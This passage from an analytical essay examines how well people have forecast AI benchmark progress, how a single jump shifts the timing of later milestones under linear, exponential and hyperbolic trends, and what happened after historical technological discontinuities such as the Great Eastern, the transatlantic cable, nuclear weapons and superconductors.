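The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimists about technology. They expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, depending on the group, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the typical individual was no more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend, though some questions favored the formula because they were about things that rarely change.

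In the survey that included Cybench, 421 people made predictions around the start of 2025. Most had found the survey through the website AI Digest, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI gives their median forecasts for the end of 2025.

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
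| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

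These forecasters hardly underestimated progress on the benchmarks, except on Cybench and OSWorld, and they overestimated it on one. This suggests that surprise depends more on a group's expectations than on anything peculiar to the technology, since people who took rapid progress seriously predicted much of it. Some of them also had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already scored 24% on FrontierMath, while the survey was open.

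A broader group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, made worse forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted a best score on a set of hard programming problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The test had only 15 problems, so solving a few more raised the score a lot. One reader pointed out that earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

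The panel also seems to have underestimated progress in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The forecast is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. According to Todd, AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a mathematical problem of this kind was about 2054, and Todd had given a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

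### Whether the errors run in one direction

Most groups underestimated how capable AI models would become and how much money they would make. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had done better but had still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. He thinks a good rule would have been to expect whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

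Some bold forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, has AI reaching superintelligence within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Later data raised their estimate to about 75%. The direction of the error also depends on what is being forecast. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) reported that forecasters had underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It found no clear bias in their predictions about the economy.

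This record probably overstates how often forecasters underestimate progress. A forecast for 2030 that is too low can be proven wrong in 2026, as soon as a model beats it, but one that is too high can't be proven wrong until 2030. The misses also aren't independent, because one strong model can beat the forecasts for several tests in the same week. Still, forecasters also underestimated progress in the two earlier contests, which used fixed deadlines that had passed.

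### Whether forecasters improve after a surprise

If people are surprised only once, their next forecasts should be about right. Some individuals did improve. After the first round of his contest, Steinhardt registered his own predictions for MATH and MMLU. The scores a year later fell within his range, as he reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

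The panels adjusted more slowly. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete half the time. In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast a stricter version that requires success 80% of the time. METR, an organization that tests AI models, had put the best model at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

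The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the long-run trend in the ordinary time horizon. METR had already noted that progress since 2024 looked faster, so the experts may have known the trend well but used an outdated estimate of it. Todd describes a similar problem in early 2025, when nobody could tell whether the faster pace would last. He often forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was a reasonable hedge but made his forecasts too low as long as the new pace held.

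People can be surprised repeatedly even if they learn from each miss. If AI jumps ahead once and then progresses at its old rate, a forecaster only has to start from the new level. If the rate itself has risen, the same correction leaves the next forecast too low, and several more may miss before the forecaster accepts that the rate has changed.

Opinions about AI's long-run importance have moved less than its test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to rate how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. This may reflect caution as much as stubbornness, since a better-than-expected coding score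 need not change anyone's view of 2040 very much.

Learning to predict AI's abilities also doesn't teach people to predict how society will react. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's well-known predictions for the years up to 2026. The technical predictions largely held up, but most of those about politics and culture did not. Nardo argues that extending a trend line works for AI capabilities, but that with political change it often can't be done or gives the wrong answer.

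## What a single jump does to the rest of a trend

After a jump, forecasters have to decide how far to move the dates of everything they still expect. The answer depends on the shape of the trend and what drives it. The arithmetic takes only school algebra, and any numbers without a source are illustrations, not estimates of AI progress.

### How much time a jump is worth

On a linear trend that rises by b units a year, a jump of J units brings every later milestone forward by J/b years, as long as the old pace then resumes. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, so it should have reached 610 by now, but a new development takes it to 800. The jump of 190 units equals 190/2 = 95 years of progress at the old pace. By this method, a measure that stands still for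 a century and then jumps back to its old trend line has no discontinuity.

On an exponential trend with doubling time d, a jump that multiplies the level by k replaces log₂(k) doublings, so later milestones arrive d × log₂(k) sooner. If d is 4 months and k is 4, the jump replaces two doublings and brings later milestones forward by 8 months. If the measure doubled only every two years, the same fourfold jump would bring them forward by four years. A jump of a given size saves less time on a faster trend because ordinary progress would have reached the same level sooner.

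The new curve stays 8 months ahead of the old one, but the absolute gap between them keeps growing. Suppose the jump takes the measure from 100 to 400, a gap of 300. A year later, after three more doublings, the measure is 3,200 instead of 800, a gap of 2,400.

After a jump in exponential progress, the capability gap over the old trend keeps growing, which is easy to mistake for a growing lead in time. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that moving an exponential curve up "even a little, early on" can bring catastrophe much closer, leaving less time to solve alignment. Critics replied that compounding doesn't move the deadline by more than the jump's own size in years. If a jump means that dangerous AI arrives in 10 years instead of 15, the jump was large from the start, worth five years of progress.

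A defender of Conjecture's post gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which then compounds at 20% a year. After ten years the extra money has grown to more than $12 billion. But if total investment started at $50 billion and also grows by 20% a year, it stays 4% higher throughout than it would have been without the discovery, a lead of about two and a half months of growth.

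Timing does matter if a discovery adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage. Adding 100 units replaces one doubling if the level is 100, but only about a seventh of a doubling if the level is 1,000.

In hyperbolic growth, a measure x follows x = C/(T − t), so the time left before the limit T is C/x. The measure grows at a rate of x²/C, so it rises four times as fast when its level is twice as high. A jump that multiplies the level by k divides the time left by k. For example, if the level doubles when ten years are left, five years remain. Every later milestone also arrives five years earlier, because each one comes a fixed time before the limit.

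The same jump doubles the percentage growth rate, from 10% a year with ten years left to 20% a year with five years left. The jump only moves the measure further along the same curve, but someone who believed the trend was exponential would conclude that it had changed the rate of progress.

| Trend before the jump | Jump | Later milestones arrive early by | Percentage growth just after the jump |
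|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, b units a year | Adds J units | J/b | Lower than before |
| Exponential, doubling time d | Multiplies the level by k | d × log₂(k) | Same as before |
| Hyperbolic, L years before the limit | Multiplies the level by k | L × (1 − 1/k) | k times as high |

### Level shift, pause and rate change

These formulas assume a level shift, in which the measure skips part of its curve and carries on from there. After a jump, the measure could instead pause until the old trend catches up, or improve at a different rate.

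Suppose a measure stands at 100 and gains 10 a year, so it would reach 200 in ten years. It then immediately jumps to 130, gaining three years of normal progress at once. If the jump is a level shift, growth continues at 10 a year and the measure reaches 200 in seven years. If progress pauses after the jump, the measure stays at 130 for three years, rejoins the old line and reaches 200 on the original date, so only the milestones up to 130 come early. If the rate rises to 20 a year after the jump, the measure reaches 200 in three and a half years.

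A commenter on Conjecture's post imagined an extreme version of a pause. Suppose everyone knew AGI was exactly ten years away, and someone had a button that would instantly complete five years of research but stop all progress for the next five years. If they pressed it, AGI would still arrive in ten years, and researchers would have five years to study a much stronger system than today's.

The paths look alike at first, so forecasters need a rule for recognizing a faster trend. AI Impacts doesn't assume a faster trend after a single discontinuity, but it generally does after two in a row, and it starts the new trend at the third point. A single jump can also mislead forecasters who extend recent averages. If a measure gained 10 in four of the past five years and 60 in the other, its average gain was 20 a year. Forecasts that extend the five-year average will be twice the true pace until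 the jump is more than five years old.

### What decides the path

The path depends above all on whether progress comes from outside inputs or builds on the level already reached. A simple formula can represent both:

yearly gain = c × R × xᵖ

Here x is the level, c is a constant, and R stands for outside inputs such as money, computer chips and researchers. The power p measures how much the existing level helps with further progress. If R stays constant, p = 0 gives linear growth, p = 1 gives exponential growth, and p = 2 gives the hyperbolic growth described above.

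Suppose a measure doubles every year, then jumps from 100 to 200. How long it stays ahead of the old trend depends on why it was doubling. If each advance builds on the last (p = 1, with constant inputs), it stays a year ahead forever. If the existing level doesn't help at all and the measure doubles only because inputs double every year (p = 0), the jump adds 100 units once, and later inputs produce the same gains as they would have anyway. The measure is then at 300 instead of 200 after one year, 500 instead of 400 after two, and 900 instead of 800 after three, so its lead shrinks from 12 months to about 7, then 4, then 2. The two trends look identical before the jump, so a forecaster can't tell from the measure's past record which one applies.

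The cause also matters for hyperbolic trends. If inputs rising on a fixed schedule produce the curve, a jump that doubles the level may double every later value without moving the limit. A measure that stands at 1 ten years before the limit would normally reach 100 about five weeks before it. After the jump, the measure would reach 100 about ten weeks before the limit, so the jump brings that milestone forward by about five weeks instead of five years.

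Paul Christiano expects part of any lead in AI to disappear. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he gives the example of AI companies buying all the available GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. The companies would get an immediate boost from training bigger models the following year. The next boost would be slower because the manufacturer, TSMC, would have to make more chips, and the one after that would have to wait for new factories.

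His main subject is agents built from language models, which he thought had received too little investment. He guesses that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would later slow it by half a day, because researchers would already have made the easy improvements. He considers anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. If the same ratio applied to a 12-month jump, the lasting gain would be 6 months, with a range of about 1 to 12 months.

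The figure can't be the same for every kind of progress. Christiano points out that speeding up everything by one day must bring the future forward by exactly one day, so if some improvements lose part of their lead later, others must gain. He thinks better and more plentiful computing hardware is among those that gain.

Another view is that progress has momentum because an impressive jump attracts money and talented people, so R rises and progress speeds up. Christiano thinks theory and the previous ten years of AI both suggest the opposite, though he admits the issue isn't completely straightforward. Both effects could also occur in turn, with new money speeding up progress for a few years until companies run short of chips.

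AI could also change the formula. In a review of growth theory, the economist Charles Jones has suggested that growth could speed up if machines replace people in producing ideas. Research effort, R, would then depend on the level of AI, x. If R rose in proportion to x, the power p would go up by one, and an exponential trend would become hyperbolic. A jump that let AI take over most research could therefore cause a lasting rate change, while a slightly smaller jump might cause only a level shift. Scarce chips or slow experiments could still limit the effect.

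### What long records suggest

Economists have faced a similar question about whole economies. According to Jones (2002), neoclassical growth models predict that a lasting change, such as more research, speeds up growth for a while, after which growth returns to its old rate but incomes stay permanently higher. He calls this a "level effect". Many endogenous growth models, which try to explain technological progress within the economy, instead predict a permanently higher growth rate. Growth in US income per person had been surprisingly stable for 125 years, which fits level effects better.

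For individual technologies, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared two ways of describing how costs fall. Writing y for the logarithm of cost, μ for its average yearly change and e or n for a random shock, they are:

- Fixed trend line: yₜ = y₀ + μt + eₜ
- Random walk with drift: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Suppose the cost of a technology normally falls by 10% a year and then unexpectedly halves. If the cost follows a fixed trend line, the shock affects only that year and the cost should return to the old line, so progress goes through something like a pause. If it follows a random walk, shocks accumulate, so the next 10% fall starts from the new, lower cost and the jump causes a level shift.

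Farmer and Lafond tested their approach on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. For various past dates, they estimated each trend from the five most recent yearly changes and forecast what came next. The random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short periods. They also found that a change in one year tended to continue in the same direction the next year, though averaging prices over each year can create this pattern. Some trends changed slope, but not often or sharply enough to make forecasting useless.

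This makes a level shift a sensible first guess after a jump. The evidence is limited, though, because many of the records covered only 15 or 20 years and measured costs instead of capabilities. The sample also excluded 13 technologies that had not clearly improved. Most of the shocks were ordinary yearly variations, so a jump worth decades of progress might behave differently.

*The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) found that most of the US economic series it studied returned to their trend after ordinary shocks, once it allowed for a one-time drop in level at the crash of 1929 and a lasting change in slope after 1973. A rare, large shock can therefore last even where small ones don't, although Perron chose in advance which two events to treat as breaks.

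Finding out what drives a trend is harder. Moore's law, in its general form, predicts a technology's cost from time, while Wright's law predicts it from cumulative production. If Wright's law holds, a jump that increases sales should also speed up later progress. But when production grows exponentially, both laws predict nearly the same costs. If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every two years, the cost also falls by 20% every two years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law gave only slightly better forecasts, and that the two laws' forecasts usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

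### New insights and the slope

Some people who study AI progress think a new insight usually changes the slope of a trend more than its level. The first version of a new technology often performs no better than the mature one it will replace, because engineers still have to work out many small details, but it has more room to improve.

Suppose an old method scores 100 and improves by 5% a year, while a new one scores 25 and improves by 50% a year. The new method overtakes the old one after almost four years. At that point the best available score starts rising by 50% a year instead of 5%, without a jump in the score itself.

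A change in a trend's slope can have a larger effect than a jump and still attract less attention. Suppose a measure doubles every 12 months. A jump that doubles it once puts it a year ahead. If an insight instead shortens the doubling time to 8 months, there is no sudden change to notice, but after two years the measure has doubled three times rather than twice. That equals the gain from the jump, and the measure gains another doubling over the old trend every two years after that.

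However, forecasters who watch the new method can anticipate when it will overtake the old one. In large fields, investors and researchers usually start paying attention well before a new technology becomes the best available. Many insights leave the slope unchanged, because the old trend already depended on a steady supply of them. Chipmakers, for instance, kept Moore's law going by finding new techniques as the old ones reached their limits.

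Software may be an exception to the claim about levels. Programmers can often turn an idea into a working program without building factories or new machines, so the first version may already be much better than what came before. Forecasters might then see the level jump and the slope steepen at the same time.

### Missing a deadline at the old pace

A jump can make preparations late even if progress continues at the same rate afterward. Suppose a dangerous capability is due in 3 years and institutions need 2 years to prepare. If they start now, they finish a year early. But if a jump today brings the capability forward by 18 months, it arrives in 18 months, and institutions that start today finish 6 months late.

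The jump left the institutions with 18 fewer months to finish, and they had only 12 to spare. If they had foreseen the jump 6 months earlier and started then, they would have finished on time.

What happens after the jump also matters. The table assumes that the jump stops short of the dangerous capability and that preparations begin the same day.

| Progress after the jump | Capability arrives after | Preparations finish |
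|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 18 months | 6 months late |
| Half the lead disappears later | 27 months | 3 months early |
| Pause until the old trend catches up | 36 months | 12 months early |
| Rate doubles | 9 months | 15 months late |

If the jump reaches the dangerous capability directly, it arrives at once and preparations are 24 months late, even if progress then stops completely.

A pause gives researchers back time after the jump, when they have a stronger system to study. Christiano guesses that an extra day for technical safety work would be worth about twice as much when AI is very powerful as it is now. By his estimate, half a day gained later would roughly make up for a day lost to the jump now.

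A level shift that may surprise people only once can still make them late repeatedly. Suppose a new dangerous capability arrives every 24 months, and the same team needs 24 months to prepare for each one. If a jump moves every arrival 6 months earlier, to months 18, 42 and 66, the team still finishes in months 24, 48 and 72. It is 6 months late every time, even after it has learned the new schedule. If it needs only 22 months for each capability after the first, it gains 2 months per round and catches up at the fourth, in month 90.

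A return to normal progress is therefore reassuring if the jump used up less than people's spare time, or if they can prepare faster than new dangers arrive. It is less reassuring on a fast exponential trend. A measure that doubles every 4 months will double six times during two years of preparation, growing 64-fold even without a jump. A fourfold jump adds only two more doublings, so slow preparation leaves institutions further behind than the jump does.

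## Progress after past technological jumps

Other technologies have much longer records than AI, and some include very large jumps. The main collection of these records is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group worked on until 2020. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

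AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have involved a sudden jump in progress by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. Researchers then looked for data on measures that each technology should have affected. For the cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, they tracked how many pounds one worker could clean in a day.

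For each new record, AI Impacts extended the previous trend as a straight line or an exponential curve and measured how many years ahead of that trend the record came. It counted anything over ten years as a discontinuity and anything over a hundred as a large one. It called a discontinuity robust if the record clearly broke from an established trend, since a surprising point in sparse or noisy data may mean little.

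By these rules, 20 of the 38 trends had at least one discontinuity. In all, 63 events produced 88 discontinuities, because one event can affect several measures. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Size in years | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Burst, then a very long stop |
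| Transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable soon failed |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | Pause |
| Transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | Lasting service |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude | 227 | Pause until 1942 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Faster progress |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 | Plateau from 1937 |
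| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 | Burst, then a plateau |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons delivery | About 500 | Little room for more speed below orbit |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 | Burst, then a plateau |

### Jumps and changes in the rate of progress

Grace noticed that the rate of progress changed fairly sharply at some point in 15 of the 38 trends. In 14 of those 15, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She wrote that if the connection is real, a jump makes further fast progress much more likely. She warned that this was a quick observation, made without careful measurement, and that anyone who wanted to rely on it should check it first.

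Of the trends whose rate changed, 14 in 15 also jumped. But people who have just witnessed a jump need to know how often faster progress follows one, and AI Impacts' totals only set limits on the answer. Of the 20 trends with a discontinuity, 14 (70%) had one that came with a sharp change in rate. Those 20 trends contained 88 discontinuities, though. If each of the 14 trends had only one discontinuity that came with a sharp change, the share of discontinuities is 14 out of 88, or 16%. The true share could be well above that, because a trend can change its rate more than once. It could also be lower if some of the sharp changes were slowdowns, although Grace's examples are mostly of progress speeding up.

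Jumps and rate changes seem to go together. Among the 18 trends without a discontinuity, at most one had a sharp change in rate. But part of the connection may come from widely spaced data. Suppose a measure rises by 1 unit a year, and historians have a figure for every tenth year. The pace then increases to 5 units a year just after one of those figures. The next figure is 50 units higher instead of 10, which counts as a 40-year discontinuity even though the measure never jumped. This could easily happen with AI Impacts' data on book production, which has one point every 50 or 100 years. The number of books doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years after it, and Grace thinks this faster growth is a clearer effect of the press than any jump.

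The way AI Impacts chose its trends probably makes the connection look even stronger. People asked for examples of sudden progress will tend to remember inventions that transformed a field and forget a one-off record that led nowhere. A search for abrupt graphs will also turn up sharp bends as well as jumps. Both would over-represent jumps followed by lasting change. Without a random sample, nobody can tell how much this inflates the figure.

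The same data bear on whether a jump surprises people only once. Of the 20 trends with a discontinuity, 14 had at least two, but many of these were in noisy records, where large departures are common. Of the 16 trends with a robust discontinuity, only four had a second robust one. A second jump may also come centuries after the first, too late to matter to the people who lived through the first.

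### Jumps followed by a pause or a failure

The *Great Eastern*, a steamship designed by the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Its owners never filled its holds, lost money for years and sold it to a company that laid telegraph cables. When it struck a rock, no dry dock was big enough to hold it for repairs. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

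Other ships kept growing in the meantime. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* gives 3,270 gross tons for the *Great Britain* of 1845, 18,915 for the *Great Eastern*, 10,499 for the *City of Paris* of 1889 and 14,349 for the *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse* of 1897. Excluding the *Great Eastern*, tonnage on this short list doubled about every 24 years between 1845 and 1897. At that pace it would have reached 18,915 tons in about 1907, the year Cunard completed the 31,938-ton *Mauretania*. Shipbuilders apparently progressed much as they would have without the *Great Eastern*, and eventually caught up with it.

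The Paris Gun has a similar history. In 1918 the German army used it to shell Paris from 75 miles away, and its shells climbed to about 42 kilometers. Nothing went higher until a V-2 rocket reached 85 kilometers in 1942. Grace suspects that such a gun had been feasible for some time but hadn't been worth building, since it fired a small payload and could only hit city-sized targets. In both cases, somebody paid for an extreme result that few others wanted, so others had little reason to build on it.

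Transatlantic communication got faster with the telegraph cable of 1858, then soon slowed again. Until then, the fastest ships took more than a week to carry a message from New York to London. The cable could send 98 words in 16 hours, but it failed after about a month, and messages went by ship again. The public lost confidence in the scheme, and Cyrus West Field, the businessman behind it, couldn't raise the money for another cable until 1864. That cable snapped in 1865, after more than a thousand miles of it had been laid. In 1866 the ship *Great Eastern* laid one that lasted.

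AI Impacts counts the 1866 transatlantic telegraph cable as another enormous jump because it was far faster than the 1858 cable. It can't have surprised many people, since they had known for eight years that such a cable was possible. Because the technology had failed in between, governments and merchants had warning time that they hadn't had before the first cable.

### Jumps followed by a burst of progress

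The Egyptian pyramids took a different course. Over about seven thousand years, the height of the tallest known structure rose from 5 meters to 13. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 meters, and within about a century four more pyramids raised the record to 146.5. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, or anything more than 20% taller until the Eiffel Tower in 1889. Just after Djoser, neither the old pace nor the new one would have been a reliable guide to how quickly the record would rise.

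Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. Between 1911 and 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material did this rose from about 4 kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) to less than 30, and physicists thought the limit was about 30. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the pace at 0.41 kelvins a year. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvins, which was surprising mainly because of what it was made of. A related ceramic reached 93 kelvins the following year. Similar materials raised the record to around 125 kelvins by 1988 and 133 by 1993. If the old pace had resumed after the 1987 jump, the record in 1993 would have been between 95 and 96.

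After 1993, the record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure did not rise for more than three decades. Physicists reached much higher temperatures in that time, up to 260 kelvins in 2019, but only under immense pressure. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, report a new record at ordinary pressure. They squeezed the material that set the 1993 record, cooled it to 4.2 kelvins and released the pressure quickly, which left it superconducting at up to 151 kelvins.

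The rate of progress after the jump therefore depends on the measure and the period. AI Impacts gives it as 5.7 kelvins a year, nearly 14 times the old rate, but its data run to 2015 and end with hydrogen sulfide, which needs high pressure. At ordinary pressure, the record rose by about 6.7 kelvins a year from 1987 to 1993 and then did not rise for over thirty years, so the average from 1987 to 2026 was about 1.5 kelvins a year. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) treats the same decades as a 27-year plateau in superconductors that started in 1988, although the record rose a little after that.

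Progress in the brightness of artificial light was equally uneven after a jump in 1943, when scientists made intense flashes with argon gas. The record had grown by about half a percent a year before then, and it grew by an average of 90% a year over the next 65 years. It did not change for the first 17 of those years, then lasers raised it by a factor of ten billion in 16 years, and then it did not change for another 19.

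### Explosive power after 1945

Over roughly a thousand years, the most powerful explosives had gone from about half as effective as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as effective. The atomic bombs of 1945 were thousands of times as effective as TNT. Grace offers several possible reasons for the jump, including a newly discovered source of energy, a sudden increase in spending, and the need for a critical mass of material before a chain reaction can start.

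The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, calls the Hiroshima bomb "very crude". It weighed about 4.4 tonnes and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3,400 times its own weight. The American B41 hydrogen bomb, which entered service around 1960, weighed only slightly more but had a yield of up to 25 million tonnes, over five million times its weight. The ratio of yield to weight had doubled more than ten times in fifteen years, whereas chemical explosives had taken a thousand years to double twice. The ratio then stopped rising, as the United States turned to smaller warheads.

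The hydrogen bomb didn't follow automatically from the atomic bomb. Scientists had the idea in 1942 but treated it as a long-term project until the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, according to *The unredacted General Advisory Committee report on the hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein, 2026). Someone in 1948 could reasonably have believed that the big surprise was over and ordinary improvement would follow.

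Whether a jump is visible also depends on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons made explosive power cheaper, so a forecaster who tracked only cost might not have noticed a jump.

### Why the old rate seldom returned

None of the cases with good records from before and after the jump looks much like a clean level shift. Later progress either took decades to catch up with the jump or sped up and then stalled. Farmer and Lafond's evidence for level shifts came mostly from small yearly variations in the cost of a single technology. The largest jumps, however, often come from a new kind of technology, such as nuclear fission or ceramic superconductors, and the old kind's pace is a poor guide to how fast the new one will improve or where it will stop.

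Technological progress often stops for years at a time. AI Impacts examined eleven records for plateaus and found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21. It identified these by eye, without a statistical test, and several plateaus fell during the Second World War, when research priorities changed. One explanation for plateaus is that engineers improve a basic design until it is about as good as it can be, and then need a new design to go further.

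Whether a burst of progress or a pause followed a jump seems to have depended on whether other people could quickly copy and extend the advance, and whether they had a reason to. Hundreds of laboratories could try new recipes for ceramics, while no shipping company wanted to build another *Great Eastern*.

### What follows a breakthrough in an industry

In *Technological Discontinuities and Organizational Environments* (1986), management researchers Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson traced the American cement, airline and minicomputer industries from their beginnings to 1980. They tracked a measure of performance in each, such as the daily capacity of the largest cement kiln, and found long periods of small improvements separated by occasional breakthroughs.

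They also measured surprise fairly directly, by comparing published forecasts of an industry's growth with what happened. The forecasts were less accurate after a breakthrough than before it. This counts against the idea that people are surprised once and then understand their new situation, although the forecasts were of sales rather than technical performance. Breakthroughs that made existing skills obsolete, which new firms tended to introduce, brought more turbulence than those that built on existing skills, which tended to come from established firms. The effects also weakened with each successive breakthrough, so industries may get used to breakthroughs.

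Anderson and Tushman's *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (1990) describes technological change as a cycle, using data on cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. A breakthrough starts an "era of ferment", in which rival versions of the new technology compete. Eventually most of the industry settles on one version, the dominant design, and small improvements follow until the next breakthrough. In these industries, the original version of a breakthrough never became the dominant design, and most technical progress took place during eras of ferment.

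On this account, normal progress returns, but only after a period in which much else changes besides the jump itself. People living through that period can't easily recognize a dominant design until afterward. Three industries are also a small sample from which to draw a general law, and firms in all three sold physical products that took years to redesign.

Later work found less regular patterns. Sood and Tellis tested seven hypotheses about how new technologies displace old ones, using the histories of 36 technologies in seven markets. They thought the theory of disruptive technologies, in which established firms fail because they dismiss an inferior newcomer, had vague definitions and too little evidence. In their data, rival technologies often overtook each other more than once. Their earlier *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), on 14 technologies, had found that performance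 tended to improve in large gains separated by long periods of no improvement. That is closer to the plateaus in AI Impacts' records than to Anderson and Tushman's steady, small improvements.

### Disputes over the method and the base rate

The estimated size of the *Great Eastern*'s jump depends heavily on the curve used for past progress. AI Impacts had no long record for ships in general, so it compared the ship with British warships and found a jump of about 400 years. But the warships' size was growing roughly along a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the jump is only 11 or 13 years. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* used length instead of weight and got about 40 years. The pause that followed the ship doesn't depend on which figure is right.

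Critics also object to measuring jumps in calendar years. A single sudden doubling counts as a hundred-year jump if a technology normally doubles once a century, but if it doubles every two years, a hundred-year jump takes 50 doublings, or an improvement of about a quadrillion times. The method therefore finds large jumps mostly in slow trends and could miss events in fast ones that everyone in the field would call a revolution. This limits what we can learn about AI from the ten cases, because AI trends are already fast before any jump, and the rate of progress has far more room to rise after a jump in a slow trend.

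Researchers also disagree about how common jumps are. Almost a third of AI Impacts' trends had a large, robust discontinuity, but it regards its figures as a loose upper bound because it deliberately looked for jumps. A review of 50 technologies, including candles, condoms and radar, aimed for a fairer sample and put the share with a big discontinuity between 8% and 24%. It relied on short written histories instead of measurements, and critics challenged several of its examples. For instance, the type of transistor that later made modern chips possible appeared in 1959 but hardly changed how fast computing was getting cheaper.

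Some of those critics accepted a figure of about 24% for a big jump at some point in a technology's history, but thought it was weak evidence about any particular moment. AI Impacts' trends averaged about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years. The rate of jumps also doesn't show what happens after them, and neither survey measured that systematically. To do so, researchers would have to choose a list of jumps without knowing what followed, then compare progress over the same number of years before and after each one.

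## Progress after jumps in AI

Recent jumps in AI are much smaller than the ones AI Impacts collected. Most amount to months of progress at the earlier rate, whereas AI Impacts required ten years for a discontinuity. That earlier rate was already fast, however. Several groups tested the models that came before and after the jumps, so there is a good record of what happened next.

### Two measures of general progress

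Single tests rarely last long enough to show a trend. As Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, point out, a test can't separate a bad model from an extremely bad one if both score zero, and the best models soon reach the top of most tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by joining many tests into one scale. It assumes that each model has an ability C, and that each test has a difficulty D and a steepness a:

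expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

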